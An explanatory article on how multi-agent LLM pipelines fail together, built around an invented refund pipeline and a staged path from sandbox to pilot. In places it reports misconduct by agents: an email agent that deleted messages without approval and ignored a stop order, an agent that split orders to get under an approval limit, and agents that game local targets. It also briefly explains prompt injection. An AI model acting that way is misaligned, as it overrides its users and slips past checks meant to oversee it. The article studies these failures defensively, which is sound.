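# Unexpected behaviour in multi-agent pipelines, and piloting with real data before scaling

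## Agents, pipelines, sandboxes and pilots

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal and chooses its own steps. A multi-agent pipeline connects several agents so that the output of one becomes the input of another. Such pipelines are hard to test because agents that pass their own tests can still produce bad results together, and because a pipeline that works in a test environment can behave differently with real customers and live systems. Organisations can deal with both problems by running a pilot before full use. A pilot is limited real use with extra safeguards and closer human oversight than the organisation plans for later.

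### What an agent is

A language model on its own only produces text. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes how that text leads to action. The model writes a call to a tool, with the details filled in. Ordinary software around the model then executes the call and may return the result to the model for another round. That software also holds the passwords and access keys, which makes it a natural place for a guardrail, meaning a limit, check, approval step or monitor that constrains what agents can do. For example, if the software rejects every payment above £100, the limit holds whatever the model writes.

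*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes the typical agent as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. A trace is the full record of such a run, including its messages, tool calls, results and changes. Reid and colleagues caution that saying an agent "plans" means that it produces outputs we would associate with planning in a human, and does not imply human-like understanding.

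Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent. Weber includes any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. In a December 2024 engineering post, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defined agents more narrowly as systems that direct their own process and tool use. It used the term "workflow" for systems that follow code paths set by a programmer. The narrower definition of an agent is the useful one for testing, because nobody can list in advance the steps a system will choose for itself.

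### What an integration lets an agent do

An integration is a connection through which an agent reads or changes another system, such as a database, a mailbox or a payment service. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorts agents' tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. Stein collected 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which a service describes the functions an agent may call. Tools that change things made up an estimated 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. Stein based these estimates on downloads and could not see whether anyone ran the tools, so the figures are better evidence of what developers install than of what agents do. Most of these tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, and financial transactions are the main example of riskier work.

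Payment companies already offer this kind of access. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation describes a server that gives agents tools for using its payment interface. The entry for Stripe's agent software on npm, a public registry of software packages, lists separate permissions for reading payment information, reading the balance and creating a refund. A developer can therefore let an agent look up a payment without letting it issue refunds.

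### Three ways to join agents

The simplest arrangement is a fixed chain, in which a designer sets the order and each agent hands its result to the next. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) includes a four-agent chain: a planner, a solver that carries out the plan, a critic that reviews the solution and a judge that gives the final answer. In the second arrangement, a central agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to specialists and combines their results. The same study includes a version with agents for mathematics, science and code working in parallel.

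A group of peers has no controller. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) presents a design in which agents take jobs from a shared queue, see what their peers are working on, and extend or correct earlier findings in a common record.

In the published case studies that Weber cites from one software platform, central control was the usual choice in 2025. For the Gradient Institute's follow-up report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents on purpose. Where customer-facing systems did have several agents, these usually worked in stages, often with only one active at a time, and each hand-off passed on all of the original context. Reid and colleagues judge that this leaves little room for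 agents to misunderstand one another.

### An invented refund pipeline

Take an invented online shop that receives 50,000 refund requests a month and handles them with a fixed chain of three agents. (The job itself is real enough: the 2026 report mentions a customer-service agent at the broadcaster SiriusXM that has authority over refunds.)

A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund. The intake agent reads the email, looks up her account and fills in a form with her name, the order number and the reason for the request. The decision agent receives the form and opens the order record, which shows a £40 kettle delivered six days ago. It reads the shop's policy, which allows a full refund on damaged goods within 30 days, and sends the payment agent an approval for £40. The payment agent calls the payment service's refund function, waits for confirmation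 and marks the order as refunded.

Only the payment agent can move money, but neither it nor the decision agent ever sees the customer's email. Each relies on what the agent before it wrote.

The three agents run in a fixed order, but the steps each one takes can vary. For one request the decision agent may check only the order record, and for the next it may also check the delivery history and the customer's earlier refunds. The shop's pipeline is therefore, in Anthropic's terms, a workflow with agents inside it.

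### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that did not appear when its agents were tested separately, and it is usually more ordinary than the term suggests.

Suppose a second customer of the invented shop writes about a broken lamp he bought two months ago but gives no order number. The intake agent finds his account and enters his most recent order, a £90 coat. The developers had tested this agent on whether it returned complete forms, and nearly all their test customers had placed a single order, so filling in a missing order number looked like good service. They had tested the decision agent separately, on forms with correct order numbers. It now receives a form with a recent order and a complaint about damage, and approves the refund. The payment agent then refunds £90 for an undamaged coat. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong or unusable result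 that raises no error.

Each agent behaved as it had in its tests, with no hidden aim or new skill. The problem arose in the handoff, when the first agent passed a guess to the second in exactly the same form as a fact from the customer. If one email in 500 causes this error, the shop makes 100 wrong refunds a month.

The 2025 report from Reid and colleagues states that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents" and describes six ways in which such collections fail. The claim is hard to dispute as logic, but how often it matters in practice depends on the design, and the industry findings of 2026 are a useful check on this. If the invented shop had passed along the original email with the form, the decision agent would at least have received the word "lamp".

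The coat refund differs from an ordinary bug, though the line is not sharp. If the payment software confused pounds with pence and refunded £4,000 for the kettle, the fault would be in one component, and testing that component alone would expose it. The intake agent and the decision agent each pass when tested separately, so finding the coat problem beforehand would have required testing them together. Conventional software also has faults that appear only when parts that seem sound are combined, and once the shop knows about the coat, an engineer may reasonably call the intake agent's guess a bug and fix it. Other cases are harder because there is no single step to repair. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that results from many actions, each reasonable on its own.

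"Emergent" causes some confusion because AI researchers also use it for abilities that seem to appear in larger language models without anyone having built them in. *Fetch.ai* (2025), a description of one company's agent architecture, uses the word this way for capabilities that OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared to have acquired. This sense concerns what a single model can do, whereas a pipeline can show emergent behaviour after someone connects its models, even if none of them has become more capable.

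Claims of emergence deserve some suspicion in any case. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks readers to examine critically whether such concepts apply to groups of models as they do to human groups. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers one way to check, using a statistical test of whether a group of agents is more than a collection of individuals. Riedl's agents played a guessing game without talking to each other and with very little feedback on how the group was doing. Groups without special instructions showed little coordinated alignment. When each agent had its own persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do, the agents' contributions began to complement one another. Researchers can measure emergence in this sense, and it changes with the wording of a prompt. Someone testing a refund pipeline doesn't need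 such a strict standard, because the coat refund would be a problem whether or not the three agents counted as a collective.

### Four stages, from simulation to full use

If separate tests miss such things, somebody has to test the whole system, eventually on real cases. In 2025, Reid and colleagues set out four stages for such testing, each exposing more people and property to harm than the last.

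The first stage is simulation and probing. The developers give the agents simplified situations and watch how they interact, to learn what sorts of behaviour they can produce together. In the invented shop, the three agents might work through a few dozen awkward emails, and a missing order number would be a good case to include. They would use mock tools, which answer tool calls with invented or recorded data, so no customers or money are involved.

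Sandboxed testing comes next. A sandbox is a realistic test environment meant to be cut off from live systems and real consequences, so harm can reach the outside only if the isolation fails. The shop would give the agents a copy of its order database, its actual policy and the same permissions they will have later, then check whether the pipeline does the job and stays within its guardrails.

The shop can test a new version on real cases before its outputs have real consequences. In a replay, the new version runs on recorded cases without acting on live systems. In a shadow run, it works on requests as they arrive, and the shop records its outputs without carrying them out.

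The pilot is the first stage at which a mistake can do real harm. The shop might send 500 requests a month through the pipeline, none above £50, with an employee approving every refund. This limits refunds through the pipeline to £25,000 a month, however badly the agents behave. The limit does not protect customers whom the pipeline wrongly turns down, or whose details end up in someone else's email. Unlike a sandbox, the pilot shows whether the agents handle real requests as they did in testing, although the extra human attention can hide problems.

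Full deployment with monitoring exposes all 50,000 requests to possible failures. The shop still has to find out whether known failures are becoming more common and whether there are others that nobody thought of. To find the unforeseen ones, Reid and colleagues suggest keeping channels open, such as user feedback, that can reveal them.

The stages come in this order because mistakes found early are easier to contain and reverse. A result that clashes with the previous stage is a reason to stop and investigate. An organisation can formalise this with a stage gate, a condition written down in advance that the pipeline must meet before it gets wider access. This advice is sensible, but it is not an experimental finding. Reid and colleagues describe the field as having emerging principles and no mature standards.

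### External validity

Even a realistic sandbox may not be enough, because its results may not hold outside the test. The 2025 report discusses this as a question of external validity and gives the example of an agent that behaves greedily in a prisoner's dilemma, a stylised game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. That agent may or may not be greedy in a complicated negotiation over real resources.

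Suppose the invented shop's pipeline handles 98 of 100 sandbox emails correctly. If the developers wrote those emails, the score applies only to the kind of emails developers write. Customers, however, forward long threads, attach photographs and complain about two orders at once. Reid and colleagues list several simplifications that can hide problems, including tidy inputs, a shorter list of tools and test runs too brief for the agents to start adapting to one another. Adding detail helps only up to a point, because a more elaborate simulation is harder to match to a particular workplace. They suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for this.

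External validity depends on the claim, so the same sandbox run can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. If the shop's £100 payment limit sits in ordinary code, and the same code runs in the sandbox and in live service, a sandbox test of the limit should carry over well. The share of customers who get the right refund is harder to estimate because it depends on what those customers write, and the sandbox contains only a guess at that. A pilot reduces the guesswork but doesn't remove it, since a March pilot on single-item orders would still leave the shop guessing about the returns that arrive after Christmas.

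## How agents that work alone can fail together

Reid and colleagues describe six failures that testers can look for in a whole pipeline: errors that spread, poor communication, shared blind spots, false agreement, wrong assumptions about other agents, and conflicting goals. They count endless loops as a communication failure, although loops have their own causes and consequences. Their examples are invented, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Other researchers have measured some of these failures, mostly on laboratory tasks.

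### Errors that later steps build on

A language model can do a difficult task well and then fail at an easier one. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a manufacturer's forecasting agent analyses seasonal demand correctly but misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. A human colleague might have questioned the figure, but agents typically accept such an input and build on it. The error also looks better supported further down the pipeline, because the planning agent sees both the forecast and a confirmation that the materials are coming.

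Something similar could happen in the invented refund pipeline. A customer writes that one glass in a set of six arrived broken, and the intake agent records "six glasses, broken". The decision agent opens the order record, which does show six glasses, and approves a £60 refund when £10 was due.

People usually estimate how such errors add up by multiplying the success rates of the steps. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) states that if each of *m* steps succeeds with probability *a*, and errors at different steps are independent, the whole run succeeds with probability *a^m*. At 95% per step, a five-step run succeeds 77% of the time (0.95^5) and a ten-step run 60%. A shop that put 50,000 requests a month through the five-step run would have errors in about 11,300 of them.

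These figures are often too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that any error ruins the result and that no later step repairs it. It also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If all five steps failed on the same muddled 5% of emails, the other 95% would be processed correctly. For a given error rate per step, overlapping errors therefore leave more correct results in a chain of different tasks, but they let more mistakes through when one agent is supposed to check another.

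Where agents talk back and forth, an error can also circulate. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this like the spread of an infection. An error grows in the early stages if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which it passes between connected agents, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ(A) rises with the density of connections. For three agents that all talk to each other, ρ(A) is 2, so an error grows if β is more than half of δ. In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0, so an error can travel down the chain but cannot keep growing by circulating. The fitted model followed the observed spread closely. Errors spread fastest in densely connected teams and in those that passed everything through a central agent.

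### Information lost at handovers

Agents can also fail when every message between them is true. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an electricity grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

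Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle lid had asked for a new lid and said she did not want her money back. The shop's form has space for her name, the order number and the reason for the request, but not for what she wants. The intake agent fills it in correctly, the decision agent approves a refund and the payment agent sends £40. Unlike the form in the coat refund, which contained a guess, this form is entirely accurate but still inadequate.

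A single agent has less of this problem because it keeps the whole history of the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "coordination tax" on teams that have to compress that history into messages. However, the rate of errors in which an agent left out something already established was 15.8% to 25.2% in the paper's baseline, and 8.3% with a central agent that combined everyone's work. A handover can lose information, but an agent that sees the output of several other agents can also notice what one of them missed. The invented shop's fixed chain has handovers but no agent that sees several others' output.

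### Loops and repeated attempts

A fixed chain can loop only if its designer lets a later agent send work back to an earlier one. Suppose the shop lets the decision agent return incomplete forms to the intake agent. A customer who checked out as a guest has no order number in her account, so the decision agent asks for one. The intake agent searches again, finds nothing and sends the same form. Each step is reasonable, but neither agent has an instruction that would end the exchange.

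Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, points out that such loops have no built-in failure signal, so operators tend to see them as timeouts or unexplained stalls. Repetition alone is a poor warning sign, because an agent that looks something up twice may simply be exploring. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied an existing list of failure types to newer models and found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

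Automatic retries cause a related problem without any conversation between agents. Suppose the shop's payment service becomes slow. The payment tool makes three attempts before it reports an error. The payment agent responds to the error by using the tool again, up to three times in total. If the agent still fails, the software that runs the pipeline restarts it, for up to three runs in total. One refund can therefore produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the payment service, and a fourth layer with the same rule would make it 81. Three attempts is a sensible setting for each layer, but the engineer who chose it for one layer may not know about the others.

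The extra calls add load to a service that is already struggling. The outcome is worse if the service has been paying the refunds and only its replies were lost. The shop could then pay the £40 refund up to 27 times, or £1,080 in all, unless every attempt carries the same reference and the service recognises the repeats. A £100 limit on each payment would not help, because each payment is only £40.

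### Blind spots that agents share

The obvious protection against a bad decision is a second agent that reviews it. Suppose the shop's decision agent errs on 5% of requests and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of requests (5% × 10%) go wrong, or 250 a month.

The calculation depends on the reviewer missing only 10% of this decision agent's errors. If both agents run on the same model, they may both read "within 30 days" as 30 days from purchase when the shop means 30 days from delivery. If the reviewer shares enough of these misreadings to miss 60% of the errors, it lets through wrong decisions in 3% of cases, or 1,500 a month. It could still do very well in testing, because developers who test a reviewer by planting mistakes will plant the ones they think of, which may not be the ones the two agents share.

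Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse". Using agents from different companies reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because their models often share training data and have similar designs and fine-tuning methods.

The same difficulty affects voting. Patel and colleagues, who work for the agent-software company Lyzr, calculate that five agents that each err 5% of the time would err only about 0.1% of the time if they decided by majority vote. The calculation assumes that the agents err independently and that those that err rarely settle on the same wrong answer. Suppose instead that 3 of the 5 percentage points come from a policy clause that every agent misreads. All five then vote the wrong way on those requests, and adding more such agents cannot bring the error rate below 3%.

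The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to combine models with different blind spots when one is weaker. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams on web research, Kim and colleagues found that those with a central agent scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher, and much of that gain came from the stronger member.

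### False agreement

Agents can also talk each other out of the right answer. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias and connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. Suppose the shop sends disputed refunds to a panel of three agents. One says confidently that the burn marks on a toaster show misuse. A second, which would have approved the refund on its own, finds the argument reasonable and agrees. The third sees that the other two agree and joins them. If the agents had answered separately, two of the three would have approved the refund.

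In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, coding, ethics and other fields as debates, in which agents answer, read each other's answers and reply over several rounds. 3,543 debates ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of them that went beyond one round. They labelled 94.9% of these as involving a failure to recover from or correct an error, and 83.4% as involving a problem with consensus.

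The first of those percentages is less informative than it looks, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of the successes, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was equally common in both groups, at 35%. But premature consensus appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failures and 8% of successes.

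Debate still did more good than harm overall. In about 21% of debates the group started with a wrong majority and ended with the right answer, while in under 4% it started with a right majority and ended with a wrong answer. On the ethics questions, however, only 3% of debates went from wrong to right, and 12% went from right to wrong. Throughout, groups overruled a correct minority more often (13.5% of debates) than they adopted its view (5.8%).

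Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but giving the agents access to source material cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required combining several facts. For the shop's panel, the source material would be the customer's photographs and original email, and providing these might well help more than adding four panellists.

These results come from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and some were small. They come from debates over answers to questions, so they provide little direct evidence about a chain of agents that use tools. A language model did most of the labelling, but the researchers compared its labels with people's judgements of 200 failed debates and found good agreement.

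### Wrong assumptions about another agent

Working with others requires some idea of what they know and what they will do. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and Reid and colleagues apply the term to agents. In their example, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles. An inventory agent orders enough stock to meet the surge at current prices. A pricing agent receives the same forecast and raises prices by 250%, which eliminates the demand just as the consoles arrive.

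In the refund pipeline, the gap might be a check that neither agent makes. A member of staff refunds a customer £40 over the phone, and then her earlier email reaches the pipeline. The decision agent applies the returns policy and leaves the payment agent to check for duplicate refunds. The payment agent takes the approval to mean that the decision agent has already checked, so the customer receives her £40 twice. Neither agent had any reason to send a message about duplicates, so no such message was lost or misread. The shop could assign the check to one of the agents in writing or, more reliably, build it into the payment software.

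### Local goals that conflict

Organisations often give each agent its own target, and agents can meet those targets in ways that harm the organisation. Reid and colleagues describe an inventory agent tasked with keeping products in stock and a cash-flow agent tasked with holding down spending. After the cash-flow agent starts requiring approval for orders over $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and ends up with too much of some products and too little of others.

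The invented shop could cause a less obvious version of this problem. If it instructs the decision agent to keep refund costs down, the agent may start asking for more photographs. If it also instructs the intake agent to close requests within a day, that agent may start marking customers who have not yet replied as "withdrawn". Refund costs would fall and requests would close on time, but people with broken kettles would not get their money back.

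Reid and colleagues consider this problem most likely when agents have separate long-term jobs and can adapt to one another. It is less likely in a chain that starts afresh with every request. But the shop's two instructions conflict from the first day, even if the agents don't adapt.

### What annotated failures show

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues compiled the best-known collection of real multi-agent failures. They gathered 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Human experts read traces and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

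Those failure rates should not guide a decision today. The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old, and a framework built for research may differ greatly from a company's refund pipeline. The list of failures has lasted better, and later researchers have applied it to newer models. However, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the list does not let a developer tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures it is likely to have.

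Better models seem to have reduced some kinds of failure more than others. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini-3-Flash showed nearly every category of failure less often than the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, even among failed runs. Pitre and colleagues found that the choice of model affected how often a group drifted away from its answer, but had no detectable effect on premature consensus, wrong framing or ignored corrections. This would make sense if stronger models made fewer mistakes of their own but still agreed too readily. The evidence is weak, however, because there are few comparisons and none follows one pipeline through successive generations of a model.

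Failure labels may also be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, notes that silent failures are common, so someone has to judge what went wrong. When several language models judged the cause from the same final answers, they sometimes disagreed.

### When several agents beat one

This might be a reason for a company to use only one agent, an option that Kim and colleagues compared with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents under a central coordinator, a group of peers, and a hybrid of the last two. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations in all, and gave each the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

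On average the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely. The changes in the table are relative, so the 80.8% gain in financial analysis means the success rate rose from 35% to 63%.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
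| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis suits a team because agents can study regulatory news, company filings and business operations in parallel before a coordinator combines the results. Crafting an object in Minecraft is less suited to a team because it takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the teams still divided up the work and used much of their budget on messages.

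Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents tends to make things worse once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. But as the table shows, one kind of team improved on a single agent's 62.9% success rate at office tasks. The rule also rests on a statistical relationship that was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks. If the rule is roughly right, though, the case for teams will weaken as single agents improve.

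The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated agents 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents generated, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and 17 times that would exceed 100%. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centrally coordinated teams failed on 53.7%, almost the same rate as single agents. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a theorem that also rules out this reading. If agents work on separate parts of a task and their errors are independent, a team of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one, so a team of three or four could not fail 17 times as often.

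Kim and colleagues encourage the misreading in their introduction, where they describe individual mistakes cascading to the final output. But in their regression, the amplification figure had no significant effect on performance after they accounted for other features of the teams.

Teams that checked their work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, while independent teams made slightly more. This is in some tension with the finding in *From Spark to Fire* that errors spread quickly through a central agent. The likely explanation is that a coordinator reduces errors when it compares the other agents' answers but spreads errors when it simply repeats them.

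The main reason for caution is that a team and a single agent had the same total budget. This makes the comparison fair, but the agents in a team have to split that budget between them. A company that gave each agent a full budget might get better results from a team, at a higher price. The researchers also did not tailor the prompts to each model.

By these standards, the invented shop's work looks poorly suited to a team. Its steps depend on one another, and one agent could probably handle far more than 45% of requests. The shop divides the work for a different reason, which the study did not measure. Only the payment agent can move money, so a customer who writes a misleading email reaches an agent with no access to payments. The shop could get much of the same protection from a single agent if ordinary code checked the amount and the order before each refund went through.

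### Emergent, or badly specified?

A sceptic could argue that these cases don't need the word "emergent". The form had no space for what the customer wanted, nobody assigned the check for duplicates, and nobody limited the total number of retries. Like the intake agent's guess about the coat, each is a gap in the specification that an engineer could close.

There is good evidence for this view. Cemri and colleagues redesigned systems without changing the underlying model and raised success by 9.4% in one case and 15.6% in another. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that the failures of any one multi-agent system are often of only a few types and tend to recur. If so, a team that records and fixes them should see fewer surprises over time, much as with other software.

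The improvements were modest, however, and left much unexplained. Clearer instructions do not always help. Pitre and colleagues found that giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often debates failed. It is also much easier to conclude that agents were badly specified after they have failed, whereas the possibility of emergent failures is a reason to test the agents together beforehand.

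Shared blind spots are the hardest case for the sceptic. The shop could give its decision agent and its reviewer perfectly clear instructions and still let through 1,500 bad decisions a month, because both agents use the same model and share its blind spots. Choosing a single model can fairly be called a design error, but the 60% miss rate appears in neither agent's instructions. The shop can only discover it by having the reviewer check the decision agent's real mistakes and counting how many it misses.

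## What live data and connected systems add

Testing the agents together in a sandbox would catch many of these failures, but a sandbox leaves out much of what agents meet in live use, such as contradictory records, very long inputs, services that fail halfway through a payment, and other people working on the same orders. It can therefore miss new behaviour as well as new errors, because an agent chooses each step based on what it has just read. An agent tends to find some way to carry on in cases its developers did not foresee, where ordinary software would often stop.

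### Missing and contradictory records

A live order may have several delivery dates, while every order in the invented shop's sandbox has only one. Suppose the courier's record says a toaster was delivered on 2 March, the shop's record still lists it as in transit, and the customer writes that a neighbour accepted it and gave it to her on 9 March. She reports damage on 5 April, which is 34 days after the courier's date and 27 days after hers. The shop refunds damaged goods only within 30 days of delivery, so the decision agent has to choose a date. Nobody told it which record to trust, because the test records never disagreed. It may therefore treat customers inconsistently, using the courier's date for this order and the customer's date for the next.

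In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their core business. They kept the unstated requirements and scattered documents that researchers usually remove. They tried 14 combinations of a model and a commercial agent product, such as Claude Code or Codex. The best combination scored 64.41 out of 100, and scores by field ranged from 30.0 in human resources to 62.0 in technology research.

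Lu and colleagues interpret these results as showing a substantial gap between research and production. The score alone is weak evidence for that, since some of the tasks may simply be hard, and only testing a tidy version of the same tasks could show which explanation is right. Newer models have also overtaken the ones they used. Comparing the same model in different software is more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex, so a company that changes the software around its agents should test them again even if it keeps the same model.

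Many companies seem poorly placed to do this. Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 firms with AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that model updates improved their product, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and seven had no explicit criteria for a good result.

### Inputs much larger than the test data

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the window has to hold all the data an agent handles as well as its conversation with the user. When the window fills up, the software around the model condenses older material, which is called compaction, and an instruction can be lost in the process. An agent that works only on small test files never fills the window.

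Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and other personal tasks, to suggest messages to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them and kept going after she told it to stop, until she shut it down at her computer. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her telling readers that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval.

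This is Yue's own account. She published screenshots, but TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* notes that the outlet could not independently verify what happened. Her explanation is also unconfirmed, though plausible. The agent later wrote that it remembered the rule, but she had just repeated the rule in her question, so its answer is weak evidence of what it had retained.

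If Yue is right, weeks of good results were almost no guide to the real inbox, because none of them involved a full context window. An approval step in ordinary code would still have worked. The invented shop could run into the same problem when a customer forwards a year of correspondence about one order. If the intake agent's instructions include a rule against guessing order numbers, compaction might remove it, and the coat refund problem would recur.

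### Instructions in the data

Agents receive both their instructions and their data as text, and a model does not always distinguish between them. An attacker can exploit this by placing commands in an email or web page that an agent will read, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. According to Tom's Hardware, readers warned Yue that one such email could have given an attacker access to every service she had connected to the agent.

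Text can have a similar effect when nobody intends harm. Suppose a customer of the invented shop forwards an old message in which a manager at another retailer wrote "please refund this in full". The intake agent fills in the form with "manager has approved a full refund". The decision agent receives only the form, which doesn't show that the manager works somewhere else. Few developers would think to put such a message in a test email.

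The shop could pass the original email along with the form, which would also have helped with the coat. But then the decision agent would be reading text from strangers too, and might follow a command in it. The shop has to weigh losing information at a handover against exposing more agents to whatever customers send. Marking the email clearly as the customer's words may help, but running checks in ordinary code before each payment is safer.

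### Other people working on the same orders

A sandbox database usually changes only when the agents under test change it. In the live shop, the decision agent might approve a refund for a broken lamp at 10:00. At 10:02 the customer accepts a replacement from a member of staff in an online chat, and at 10:03 the payment agent refunds her. She ends up with a new lamp and her money back, although the order record was correct when the decision agent read it.

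The shop's pilot makes this more likely, because an order may change several times between the decision agent reading it in the afternoon and an employee approving the refund the next morning. The approval step protects against bad decisions, but the delay means that a decision that was right when the agent made it may be wrong by the time it is approved. The payment software can reread the order just before paying and stop if anything relevant has changed.

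Requests also overlap. At 50,000 a month, the shop receives about 1.2 requests a minute around the clock. If each takes three minutes, three or four are in progress at once, and more in busy hours. A tester who sends one email at a time will never see how requests interfere with each other. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, examined 433 open-source agent systems and found that 6.0% used a single conversation for all requests, so every user shared it. Such a system works with one tester, but with real customers it could put one person's address on another person's form.

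### A refund paid twice

Even without several layers of retries, a single sensible retry can cause a second payment if the reply to the first request is lost or late. Suppose the invented shop's payment tool reports a timeout if it gets no reply within ten seconds. The customer with the cracked kettle lid is due £40, and the payment service is responding slowly that morning.

| Time | Payment agent | Payment service |
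|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Requests a £40 refund | Receives the request |
| 10:00:04 | Waits | Pays £40, but its reply is delayed |
| 10:00:10 | Receives a timeout error | Has still not replied |
| 10:00:12 | Requests the refund again | Receives what looks like a new request |
| 10:00:13 | Marks the order as refunded | Pays another £40 and confirms it |

The customer has now received £80, but the order record shows one refund of £40 and the trace ends with a success, so this is a silent failure. If it happens to one refund in 1,000 and the shop pays 40,000 refunds a month, about 40 customers a month will be refunded twice.

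A timeout means only that no reply came in time. The agent receives the same error whether the request was lost or the service has already paid, but it should retry only if the request was lost.

A mock payment tool that always answers at once never produces that error, so the agent never has to decide how to respond. Adding simulated errors may make matters worse. In most simple mocks, an error means that no payment took place, so retrying is always correct. Developers who tune the agent to do well against such a mock will encourage the habit of retrying that causes double payments in live use. To expose the problem, the mock must record a payment, withhold its reply, and count how many payments the customer has received.

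A service can recognise repeated requests by a unique key, which engineers call an idempotency key. The payment software creates and saves a key for the refund before the first attempt, then sends that key with every attempt. The service stores the key with the result, and if the key arrives again, it returns the stored result without paying again. In the example, the service would have answered the 10:00:12 request by confirming the £40 it paid at 10:00:04.

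This works only if the key identifies the refund rather than the attempt to issue it. Keys provide no protection if a language model makes up a new one for each call, so it is better to have ordinary software generate them. The order number alone is a poor key, because a customer who reports one broken glass on Monday and another on Thursday may be due two refunds on the same order. The service also has to store the key for as long as the shop might retry. Even a well-designed key would not prevent a duplicate if a member of staff refunds the customer by phone, because that is a separate request with its own key.

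### Runs that last for days

Most sandbox runs end within minutes, but a live run may wait over a weekend for someone's approval, and the system it runs on may restart in the meantime. Companies often run agents in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Platforms such as Docker and Kubernetes routinely replace containers, for example to install an update, and this deletes anything stored only inside the old container.

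However, agents often depend on saved conversations and half-finished work. Mastouri and colleagues compared the documentation of these platforms with that of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. They derived 14 guarantees that a deployment has to provide but that neither set of documentation states. As with the coat refund, the combination can fail even when each part behaves as its developers intended.

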